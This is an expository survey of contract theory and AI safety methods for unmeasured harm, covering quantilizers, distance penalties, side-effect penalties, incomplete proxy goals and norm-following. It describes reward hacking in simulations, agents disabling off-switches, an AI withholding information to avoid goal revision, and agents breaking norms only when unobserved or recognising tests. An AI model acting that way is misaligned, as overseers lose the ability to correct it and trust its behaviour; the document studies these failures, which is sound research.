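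Suppose p is 1 and t hours of a private activity are worth 1.5t − t²/2 to the worker. If α is 0.8, he spends 0.7 hours on it, at an average value of 1.15 per hour. This is more than p, so they gain together if she allows it. If α is 0.2, he spends 1.3 hours on it, at an average value of only 0.85 per hour, so she should ban it. The cutoff is α = 0.5.

Poor measurement calls for weak incentives, so a principal should restrict outside activities most where performance is hardest to measure. A salesperson on commission can have a lot of freedom, while an official on a fixed salary needs rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. On this account, a principal who weakens the incentive, as the second view recommends, should usually also restrict the agent more.

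The principal can also divide tasks between agents by how easy they are to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider two identical workers and a large number of small tasks. In the best arrangement, only one worker is responsible for each task. One worker gets all the hard-to-measure tasks, with weak incentives and a lighter workload, and the other gets the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives. For example, a school could pay one teacher a salary to teach higher-order thinking and pay another by test scores to teach basic skills, so that the second teacher has no unmeasured task to neglect.

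Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely a principal can split up work. The worker who produces the output often determines its quality too. Similarly, the principal usually can't make someone else responsible for avoiding unmeasured harm, because the worker causes it by taking shortcuts in the measured task.

The employer in that model also knows every private activity and what it is worth to the worker. A ban can't name an action nobody has foreseen, and a list of permitted actions excludes it only if the descriptions are narrow enough. For example, "Make the program pass its checks" is too broad, because it permits both an honest repair and deleting the checks.

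### Choosing from trusted behaviour

The principal can point to behaviour she already trusts, such as the way competent people do the job, instead of describing the permitted actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) presents one such method, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution D, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction in proportion to D. When q is 1, it imitates trusted behaviour, and as q approaches zero, it picks the best-scoring action that trusted behaviour ever includes.

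Discarding the rest of the distribution makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Multiplying each action's probability by its harm and adding up gives

E[h] under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × E[h] under D

If q is 0.1 and trusted behaviour does 0.01 units of harm on average, the quantilizer does at most 0.1 units on average. This holds no matter which actions do the harm or how much any one of them does. For example, if an action does 1,000 units of harm and people take it once in 100,000 decisions, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000. A system that maximised the score would take that action every time if it scored best, doing 1,000 units of harm each time.

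The bound therefore holds even when no single action's harm has a known ceiling, a case in which every incentive contract failed. The principal needs to know only the average harm of trusted behaviour. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other method does better under these conditions. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as D does, all the harm might come from that action, and the bound would fail. If it took an action that D never includes, the loss would have no limit. The best method within these limits raises the probability of the highest-scoring actions to 1/q times their probability under D and drops the others, which is what a quantilizer does.

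The best q depends on how much harm trusted behaviour already does. Suppose trusted actions yield outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 100. The top fraction q then averages 100 − 50q, and the principal's guarantee, before any pay, is

100 − 50q − E[h]/q

where E[h] is the average harm under D. This is highest at q = √(E[h]/50), as long as that is no more than 1.

| Average harm of trusted behaviour | Best q | Guarantee at the best q | Guarantee at q = 0.1 | Guarantee from imitation |
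|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 98.6 | 94.9 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 85.9 | 85 | 49 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 55.3 | −5 | 40 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | −405 | 0 |

When trusted behaviour is nearly harmless, the principal can select from a very small top fraction of actions and do almost as well as if there were no hidden harm. But if trusted behaviour causes 10 units of harm on average, selecting from the top tenth could leave her worse off than not using the system.

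She must also know the average harm of trusted actions, not just their average net effect. Suppose half of all trusted actions bring an unmeasured benefit of 1,000 and the other half do 1,000 of harm. The average net effect is zero, so the behaviour looks safe. But if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 does 1,000 of harm every time. Carey proves that if unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* considers such unbounded effects the realistic assumption for a fully autonomous system with a general task, whose actions can have complex later effects.

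Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple computer tasks, using recordings of people as the trusted behaviour. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward. Systems trained only to maximise the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than those systems. The quantilizer that kept the top 1 percent also did much better than plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game in which the only unmeasured effect was a penalty for trapping the ball, so it was the one task where the theory's guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers had a limited set of recordings and could only approximate the ideal choice rule.

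A quantilizer is a way to design an agent rather than a way to pay one. Carroll's agent chooses whichever action pays him best, and a higher reward for better scores would not persuade him to choose at random among good actions. The designer of an AI system can try to build in that rule, but in a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, one contributor said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

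### Staying close to a reference policy

A quantilizer treats the score as reliable except for hidden harm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead starts from a reference policy, a known way of behaving such as typical human driving. It assumes that the score, or proxy, has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions this policy produces. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount.

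In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars influenced the flow of human drivers. Higher average speed normally goes with shorter journey times, so it is a reasonable proxy for them. But cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's entry ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway and left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block ramps, so the correlation in ordinary driving did not reveal this problem.

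Let p be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Let d measure how far its behaviour has moved. To find d², take how often the new policy does each thing in each situation, divide by how often the reference policy does it, average this ratio over the new policy's behaviour and subtract 1. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (p − √(1 − r²) × d)

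where the true gain is also in standard deviations. The new policy is certain to be an improvement if p is greater than √(1 − r²) × d.

This formula applies to a quantilizer making a single decision. The quantilizer takes each of its actions 1/q times as often as before, so d² is 1/q − 1. If scores follow a bell curve, a given improvement requires the following correlation.

| Fraction kept, q | Gain in score, p | Distance, d | Correlation needed |
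|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 3 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 9.9 | 0.96 |

Stricter selection moves the behaviour further from the reference much faster than it raises the score, so it calls for a much better proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that deducts a multiple of d from the proxy reward, and tried it on five tasks. In the pandemic task, the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns. In the blood glucose task, it put saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health. In the tomato task, it also rewarded a robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appeared to be watered. In the language model task, a small reward model provided the proxy reward and a larger one provided the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs; higher is better.

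| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy minus penalty for distance | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

The penalty prevented the collapse in every task. In the traffic and blood glucose tasks, it also achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it achieved only 11 percent. These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers picked by looking at the true reward. A designer who can't see the true reward would have to guess the strength and would probably do worse.

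Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst of all the true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. Their bound is

true gain ≥ r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(d² − p²)

The new guarantee becomes positive at the same point as the earlier one and is never lower. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and r = 0.9, the new guarantee is 0.52 and the earlier one is 0.50. In tests on the same kinds of task, the new method had better worst-case results than the earlier method.

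Neither bound covers actions that the reference policy never takes. Liu and colleagues note that the true reward for such actions can be arbitrarily bad, because the correlation doesn't constrain it. They also found that policies trained with the earlier method still took some of these actions because the network that estimates the distance was undertrained. More training reduced the problem. When they calculated worst-case results, they left out runs containing such actions and separately reported how often they occurred. Their worst-case results therefore measure robustness to a misleading score for familiar actions, not to the unforeseen actions covered by Carroll's theorem.

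### Many decisions in a row

A limit on each decision can fail to limit the combined effect of many decisions. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from the blood glucose task, in which a policy gives only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no limit on single actions can guarantee anything about the true reward over a longer task, so their distance d also counts the situations that the policy reaches.

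Quantilizers have the same weakness. If the system quantilizes each of n decisions separately, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as trusted behaviour would. With q at 0.1, three decisions can raise the average harm from 0.01 to 10. The factor stays at 1/q if the total harm is the sum of the harm from each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes a similar assumption, that the harms are independent, to extend quantilizers to repeated decisions. That assumption fails for two drugs that are safe alone but dangerous together, and a system that picks them in separate decisions could combine them far more often than doctors do.

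Quantilizing whole plans avoids this problem because the system makes only one choice, but it loses most of the gain when the plan is long. Suppose each step of trusted behaviour independently yields a value between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely.

| Steps in the plan | Average per step, top tenth of each step | Average per step, top tenth of whole plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
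| 2 | 95 | 85 |
| 100 | 95 | 55 |

Imitation would average 50. Good and bad steps tend to cancel out over a long plan, so even the best tenth of 100-step plans are only a little better than average. Over long tasks, the principal can keep either the factor of 10 or most of the benefit of selection, but not both unless she knows that harm does not depend on combinations.

### Penalties for side effects

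Another way to restrict an agent is to let it take any action but reduce its reward for changing the world more than the task requires. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a method called attainable utility preservation, based on the idea that damage usually makes many other goals harder to achieve. If a robot wrecks a machine, every later job that needs the machine becomes harder, whatever the designers really wanted.

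The designers give the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could still achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in situation s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose that if a robot does nothing, it could achieve 10 on one goal and 6 on another. If it knocks over a vase on its way across the room, these become 10 and 2. The change is 4 out of 16, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty is about 0.17. The robot walks around the vase if the detour costs it less than that. The formula also penalises increases in what the agent could achieve, since otherwise an agent could escape being switched off without any penalty.

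In small simulated worlds, five random goals were enough for agents to avoid side effects that nobody had described to them. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that in larger simulations, a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects with only a modest loss of performance. The simplest version of the method failed one of the original tests, in which the agent could disable its off-switch. It compared the two futures only one step ahead, which missed most of the effect because the shutdown would have come two steps later. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing the futures over several steps instead. Agents also never finished the task when the penalty weight λ was above 1.

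A badly chosen penalty can cause harm of its own. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built small worlds to bring out such effects:

- If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.
- If the comparison is with a world in which the agent never acted, an agent earns its reward by saving a vase from falling off a belt and then puts the vase back, so that it breaks as it would have done anyway.
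- If the penalty depends only on whether the agent can restore the earlier state, breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one.

Their own version compares each action with doing nothing at that moment and measures how much harder the action makes it to reach other states. It avoids all three problems, but they don't claim there are no others.

None of this yet gives the principal a guarantee. If she knew that harm was never more than some multiple of the penalty, she could deduct that multiple from the reward, and the reduced reward would never overstate what she gets. The tests show only that harm and the penalty often go together. An agent that reads private medical records, for example, may do serious harm while leaving its ability to pursue other goals almost unchanged.

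*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be weaker AI models. The method raises the weight of the penalty after each bad outcome and lowers it after good ones. This provably keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes close to or below a chosen target, and in tests on software repair and text-based games the rates were close to the targets. But the weight rises only if somebody observes the bad outcome, so the method controls harm that is measured late but not harm that is never measured.

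### What the principal gives up

Carroll's contract lets the principal share in the gains from the agent's discoveries. Under a half share, if the agent finds a method that yields 180 at the same cost of 25, he uses it and she keeps 90. If she had confined him to the known action, she would have kept 75. The half share leaves her better off whenever the new method yields more than 150 and does no harm. She therefore loses little by confining the agent if she expects only small improvements, but loses most of what she wanted if she hired him to find something new.

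Quantilizers and reference policies both restrict the use of excellent but unusual methods. If people would think of such a method once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 uses it at most once in 100,000. It never uses a method that people would not think of at all. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) derives a limit on the resulting loss for a system that picks among a language model's outputs while staying near a reference distribution. The limit on how far the system can fall short of an alternative policy rises the more that policy favours outputs that are rare under the reference. If the alternative relies on outputs that the reference never produces, the result gives no limit. Weakening the pull towards the reference allows a better score, but it also lets the system concentrate more on a few outputs, where errors in the score do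 the most damage.

Side-effect penalties are less restrictive about new methods, because they permit a new method if it leaves other options roughly unchanged. They would still discourage a discovery that is valuable because it changes a great deal, such as a cheaper process that makes a whole factory's equipment obsolete. A principal can also inspect a promising new method and add it to those she trusts, but to do that safely, she has to judge the harm that she could not measure.

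## Fourth view: revise the goal and rely on the agent's own norms

On the fourth view, a fixed goal does not stay safe for long if it covers only part of what the principal values. She should revise the goal as she sees its effects. She should also want an agent that respects the limits she forgot to state.

### Why a partial goal goes wrong

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who can change the world only through a robot. She values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point she can have more of one only by giving up some of another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The robot receives a proxy goal that depends on only J of the L attributes. It then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as possible.

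By their Theorem 1, if the robot settles on a final state, that state has every unmentioned attribute at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could score higher by lowering one of them slightly and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. Carroll's principal fears an unforeseen action that the agent may or may not have, whereas in this model the damage comes from ordinary trade-offs, and every robot that fully optimises the proxy causes it.

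In their example, the designers of a recommendation system value four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more expensive, and well-being is the hardest. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. If no attribute can fall below zero, the robot reduces diversity and well-being to zero and raises the other two to √50, or about 7.07 each, for a total of about 14.1.

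The table shows what the robot does from a starting state with plenty of diversity and well-being, assuming the robot treats the two attributes in each pair alike.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while total value rises and then falls. Over the last 0.1 increase in the proxy, total value falls by almost 2 units. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in language models, whose scores keep improving after the quality of their answers has stalled and begun to fall.

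The loss in this example is limited because the attributes cannot fall below zero. A proxy that included three of the four attributes would end at about 17.3, which is better than the starting point, so a robot with an incomplete goal can be better than no robot.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of value u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. If the condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually drives value below any level, however low, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. If it fails for some u, the robot can maximise some incomplete proxy while value keeps returning to at least u.

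The proof extends the reasoning behind Theorem 1. Because the set is compact, one of the states worth at least u has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an unmentioned attribute and raise a mentioned one. The new state scores higher than any state worth at least u, so a robot that keeps raising its score must end up in a state worth less than u.

Suppose there are two attributes, both starting at zero, and each unit the robot adds to the mentioned one takes a unit from the other. If a gain is worth half as much as an equal loss, the person loses half a unit of value for each unit moved. She loses 50 if the unmentioned attribute can fall to −100, and her loss has no limit if that attribute has no minimum. If gains and losses were always worth the same, she would lose nothing, and the theorem's condition would not hold. The condition is plausible when people value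 each extra unit of something less the more of it they already have. The minimum limits her loss in the same way that the ceiling H limits harm in the contract model.

These theorems cover only proxies that leave out an attribute. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's objection that a proxy could instead mention every attribute in a simplified way. They then prove that such a proxy can also do damage if it gets the trade-offs wrong. For example, a restaurant's AI system whose proxy includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely. The damage depends on the size of the error. In the recommendation example, a proxy that gives revenue and engagement twice the weight of the other two attributes ends at a total of about 19, and one that gives them ten times the weight ends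 at about 15.5.

Cross and colleagues also show that in a continuous world, any imperfect test of agreement with human values will pass some goal that leads to the worst possible state. They construct such a goal by adding a very thin spike to the true values at that state. They note that this proves such goals exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about her values to make a fixed, outcome-based goal safe for a very capable agent.

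### Freezing what the goal leaves out, or updating the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is a robot that leaves every attribute omitted from its goal unchanged. The proxy is then the person's true utility with the other attributes held at their current values, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the robot may be unable to make any gain. At the start of the recommendation example, the four attributes use up the whole budget of 100, so a robot that must leave diversity and well-being unchanged cannot improve anything. Penalties for side effects are an attempt to make the robot protect the omitted attributes, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

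In the second remedy, the person checks on the robot at regular intervals and can give it a new proxy or switch it off. This alone does not guarantee her any gain, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny increase in a mentioned one. In the worst case, she therefore does best to switch it off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only as much as it must to raise the proxy. The person should then mention the most sensitive attributes, those that give her the most extra value from one more unit of resources. Theorem 3 shows that near the current state, any increase in this proxy increases true value. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive attributes, and she can let the robot raise them to 5. If the robot has already raised them to 7 by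 her next check, the total is back at 16 and she has gained nothing.

The two remedies work better together. She can mention the most and the least sensitive attributes, freeze the others, and choose again at each check. In the example, the robot first evens out revenue and diversity at 5 each, for a total of 18. It then evens out engagement and well-being, which raises the total to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure leads to the best state when the trade-offs are smooth and have diminishing returns.

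This approach makes strong assumptions about both the robot and the person. The robot must change the world slowly compared with the time between checks, and it must not stop the person from changing its goal. The efficiency assumption also excludes the kind of unforeseen action that defeats Carroll's contract, because such an action can do harm without freeing any resources. At each check, the person must know how much she values every attribute, including those she left out of the goal. If she knows this, she can measure the harm, but too late to include it in the original goal.

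A capable agent may also anticipate the revision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a robot that predicts a change to its reward might withhold information to keep the old one. When people renegotiate a contract, the original terms set the starting point for bargaining. They suggest that designers might likewise have to "buy out" an advanced AI system before it would accept a better goal.

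### Harm that comes to light late or cannot be undone

Suppose the recommendation robot raises revenue and engagement by one unit a month, and the person learns about the state of the system a month late. She stops the robot at 6 units instead of 5 and loses about half a unit of value. If she learns two months late, she loses 4 units. She can recover the loss by giving the robot a new proxy based on diversity and well-being, but only if the damage is reversible, and users who left the community may not come back.

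Regular checks can cap the harm in the contract model. If a harmful method does the principal at most 2 units of harm a week, and she always discovers and bans it within five weeks, it can do at most 10 units of harm in total. In the running example, her guarantee is then 15 instead of minus infinity. But an agent with three such methods could use them one after another and do 30 units of harm, and she would do better not to hire him. She also needs to know the weekly limit, and a method that can do all its damage in a day has no such limit.

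When a mistake is irreversible, an agent can't learn from it by trial and error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) presents a method that makes the total chance of catastrophe approach zero if the agent can ask for help. Earlier results implied this only for the average chance per decision, and an average of one in 1,000 still means about ten catastrophes in 10,000 decisions. Some earlier methods work without help, but their agents must know from the start a safe way to behave, return periodically to the starting state, and observe the harm their actions cause. An agent can't meet the last condition if nobody measures the harm it does.

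*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks a human mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. In theory it does nearly as well as the mentor and needs less and less help, but the mentor has to recognise the danger. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but may abstain from acting. Abstaining earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. If every situation is very different from anything the agent knows, it has no safe way to find out which actions are good. A principal who faces unlimited harm from an unknown agent is in much the same position, and she can abstain by not hiring.

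### How people fill the gaps in a contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see reason for optimism in human contracts, which also leave out most of what matters, yet people rely on them every day. A cleaner who earns a fixed sum per room knows not to read the letters on the desk, although her contract does not mention them. Law and culture supply the missing terms. Courts read implied terms into contracts, and people criticise or stop dealing with those who ignore shared norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that researchers should try to build AI systems that can use these outside norms to fill the gaps in an incomplete contract, as people do.

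An agent that fills gaps in this way has to identify the implied term and then act on it. Language models are already good at identifying the term. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, removed negotiated terms from real contracts and asked readers to predict them from the rest of the text and a situation in which they would apply. Language models were right 88 percent of the time, experienced lawyers 59 percent, and lay people about half the time. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but only about 60 percent accurate when it was unusual. Every missing term dealt with an event that the parties had foreseen, so the experiment is weaker evidence about actions that nobody thought of.

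Models do less well when they have to act on an unstated requirement. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated requests with hidden constraints, such as a need for privacy or a risk of disaster. The models could discover the constraints by exploring, but the best model succeeded on only 48.3 percent of the requests.

People also follow norms partly because others enforce them. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI agents need "normative competence", the ability to notice social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust. Such an agent could keep up with changing norms, unlike one with a fixed list of values. But harm that nobody notices brings no sanction, so the agent would have to predict how people would react if they knew. The essay draws on Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator,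 a neutral observer whom a moral person imagines in order to judge their own conduct.

Courts do not solve this problem either, because they fill gaps in a contract only after a dispute has begun. Kolt (2026) warns that conventional monitoring and enforcement may not work for AI agents, which act quickly and at large scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret.

### An agent that gives weight to harm

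Suppose the agent has absorbed such norms and acts as if each unit of harm cost him γ. The following calculation is original. The known actions are harmless, so any other action must be worth at least U₀ to him after he subtracts γ times its harm. This means αE[y] ≥ U₀ + γE[h], and the principal's guarantee changes to

E[y − h − w(y)] ≥ ((1 − α)/α) × U₀ + (γ(1 − α)/α − 1) × E[h]

If γ is at least α/(1 − α), the last term cannot be negative, and she has Carroll's full guarantee again even if harm has no ceiling. If the agent's share is one half, he must mind the harm as much as she does. With a smaller share he can mind it less, because he gains less from a higher measured outcome. Her guarantee therefore holds at any share up to γ/(1 + γ). The table applies this to the running example with no ceiling on harm.

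| Agent's weight on harm, γ | Best share | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 16.7 |
| 2/3 | 0.40 | 22.5 |
| 1 or more | 0.50 | 25 |

If the weight is below one third, no share both gets the known action done and keeps the principal safe. But even a very small weight makes flat pay safe if the agent can idle and gets no private benefit from harm, because he then strictly prefers idling to any harmful action. The principal therefore no longer depends on how he breaks ties.

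The calculation also gives a reason for moderate rewards in AI training. Rewards there don't reduce the principal's payoff, but a strong enough reward for the task outweighs any fixed concern about harm. Her guarantee survives only if α is no greater than γ. Suppose γ is 1 and outcomes can go up to 200. With α at 1, she is guaranteed at least 75. With α at 10, the system would accept up to 1,025 units of harm to reach an outcome of 200, which could leave her with −825.

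A principal who plans for the worst case can still use whatever she knows about the agent. In *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024), for example, the principal knows that her team members are identical and work independently, and she guards against everything else. The best contract is then no longer linear. In the same way, she could use the weight an agent gives to harm if she knew it. But he reveals this weight only when he has to choose between avoiding harm and earning a reward, and she cannot see the harm. Doing the known, harmless work well reveals nothing about it. An agent who gives harm no weight could have produced everything she has observed, so the worst case has to include him.

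### Training models to respect unstated limits

The designer of an AI system can try to give it the values she wants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it to train them. Anthropic wants Claude to use judgement when weighing the values at stake in avoiding harm. Yuval Shany reads the document as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. A standard can apply to an action that nobody foresaw because, unlike a rule, it does not have to describe what it forbids.

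Other researchers train agents to discover unstated rules. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and Luo, 2026) adds a component that studies an agent's past attempts, infers the hidden rules of its environment and advises it on what to do next. Average scores on five text-based tasks rose by 14 to 19 points. The agent can learn these rules because breaking one makes it fail, but if it harms someone outside the task, it may still succeed and so learn nothing from the harm.

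It is also hard to tell what a model has learned about its limits. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a small language model that learned five artificial constraints on writing recipes. Standard training on examples made the model worse at stating the constraints, so obeying a limit and reporting it are separate abilities. The constraints were narrow and low-stakes, so the result may not carry over to safety rules.

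Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, doubt that reward can instil a norm at all. Their example is an AI agent that negotiates a deal by email and must never disclose the private messages it handles. A person who holds this norm would not treat closing the deal as a reason to disclose anything. Reward can only attach a penalty to disclosure, and a large enough gain outweighs any penalty. In the calculation above, the penalty is a finite γ, while the norm would rule out the trade altogether.

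Training also penalizes a violation only when someone notices it. An agent that discloses only when nobody would notice gets the same reward as one that never discloses, except when an unnoticed disclosure is the only way to close a deal, and then it gets more. If this happens in one training episode in 50 and a deal is worth 1, the agent that discloses gets 0.02 more reward per episode on average. Training therefore favours that agent, and more strongly when the reward for closing deals is higher. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reports a related problem called norm avoidance in agents that learn norms through reward.

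Baum and colleagues do not claim that trained models behave like the second agent. They argue that nobody can tell from behaviour, because a model that complies when it seems to be unobserved may have recognised a test. They acknowledge that training on examples, or on documents that explain norms, sets no penalty for a violation. Their argument about penalties therefore does not apply to such training, which also provides no evidence of how the model behaves when unobserved.

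Proponents of this view recommend making it impossible to violate norms that no gain should outweigh, as on the third view, but only where someone can specify the violations in advance. They also suggest putting less pressure on agents to finish a task by any means, for example by rewarding an honest report that the task is impossible. They expect this to make violations rarer, but not to eliminate them.

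Giving an AI system values of its own may also make it harder to supervise. In a comment on *Claude's new constitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader objects that if designers give a system complicated goals, they can no longer treat its failure to cooperate as a clear warning sign. The system may refuse a task because it saw a harm that the principal missed or because its values differ from hers, and if she cannot measure the harm, she may be unable to tell which.

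## Whether unmeasured harm is bounded as agents become more capable

The four views disagree about what happens to unmeasured harm as agents become more capable. Measuring harm and charging the agent for it is enough if the unmeasured part stays small, and weaker incentives are enough if harmful methods continue to take the agent more effort than honest ones. People who would restrict the agent's actions or shape its values doubt that either condition will last.

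In the contract model, a more capable agent is one with a larger set of actions. Carroll's guarantee already allows for every action the agent might have, so a larger set cannot lower it. If the principal learns of a new action, her guarantee stays the same or rises.

The ceiling H is the largest unmeasured harm that any action available to the agent could do, so it can rise but not fall as he gains more actions. In the running example, the principal's guarantee under a half share is 25 − H, so she needs to know whether H levels off, and at what value.

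### Whether agency losses stay ordinary

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that losses from delegation grow roughly in proportion to the activity delegated. If people get twice as much value from their agents, they probably also lose twice as much to hidden actions. The agents collect about twice as much in agency rents, meaning what they earn beyond the minimum needed to hire them.

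Suppose a more capable agent works at k times the scale, so that the known action yields 100k at a cost of 25k. Without harm, the guarantee is 25k. The table starts from a possible harm of 10 at k = 1 and compares harm that grows in proportion to k, as Hanson's rule implies, with harm that grows in proportion to k².

| Scale k | Guarantee, harm of 10k | Guarantee, harm of 10k² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
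| 2 | 30 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | −60 |
| 10 | 150 | −750 |

Hanson knows of nothing in the literature on agency to suggest that losses become large enough to make people worse off overall. Economists have found that delegation is harder when information is noisy, when an agent has no close substitutes and when agents can easily coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are typically modest. Hanson therefore puts the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that more capable advisers would leave the child worse off.

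Hanson was answering Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who had predicted that society would increasingly pursue whatever it can measure and that some AI systems would come to seek influence. He took this to mean enormous agency losses. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether he meant that, and he said no. Christiano expects delegation to make people richer in absolute terms. But the rents also enrich AI systems, so people end up with a smaller share of influence over the future, and they become poorer in absolute terms only if a conflict follows. On this account, the agent's pay is a source of unmeasured harm, and the main loss comes after the delegated work is over, because the agent can save its pay and later use it against the principal.

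Other writers fear an accident during the task itself. Carlier and Davidson cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification. It finds a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The acidity of the water is the measured outcome, and the lost oxygen is the unmeasured harm.

Carlier and Davidson doubt that the literature offers much insight into such accidents. Most models assume that the principal knows everything the agent can do, which rules them out. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model in which the principal unknowingly rewards a disaster. He suggested that economists may have given such models little attention because the conclusion follows so directly. Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than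 the agent. They consider the existing models brittle because small changes in the assumptions can change the results.

Their first point also answers Hanson's remark about perfectly rational agents. Such an agent never errs in choosing among the actions in the model, but the economist who wrote the model decided what those actions were. An agent with three known actions can therefore be perfectly rational without being capable in the sense that matters here.

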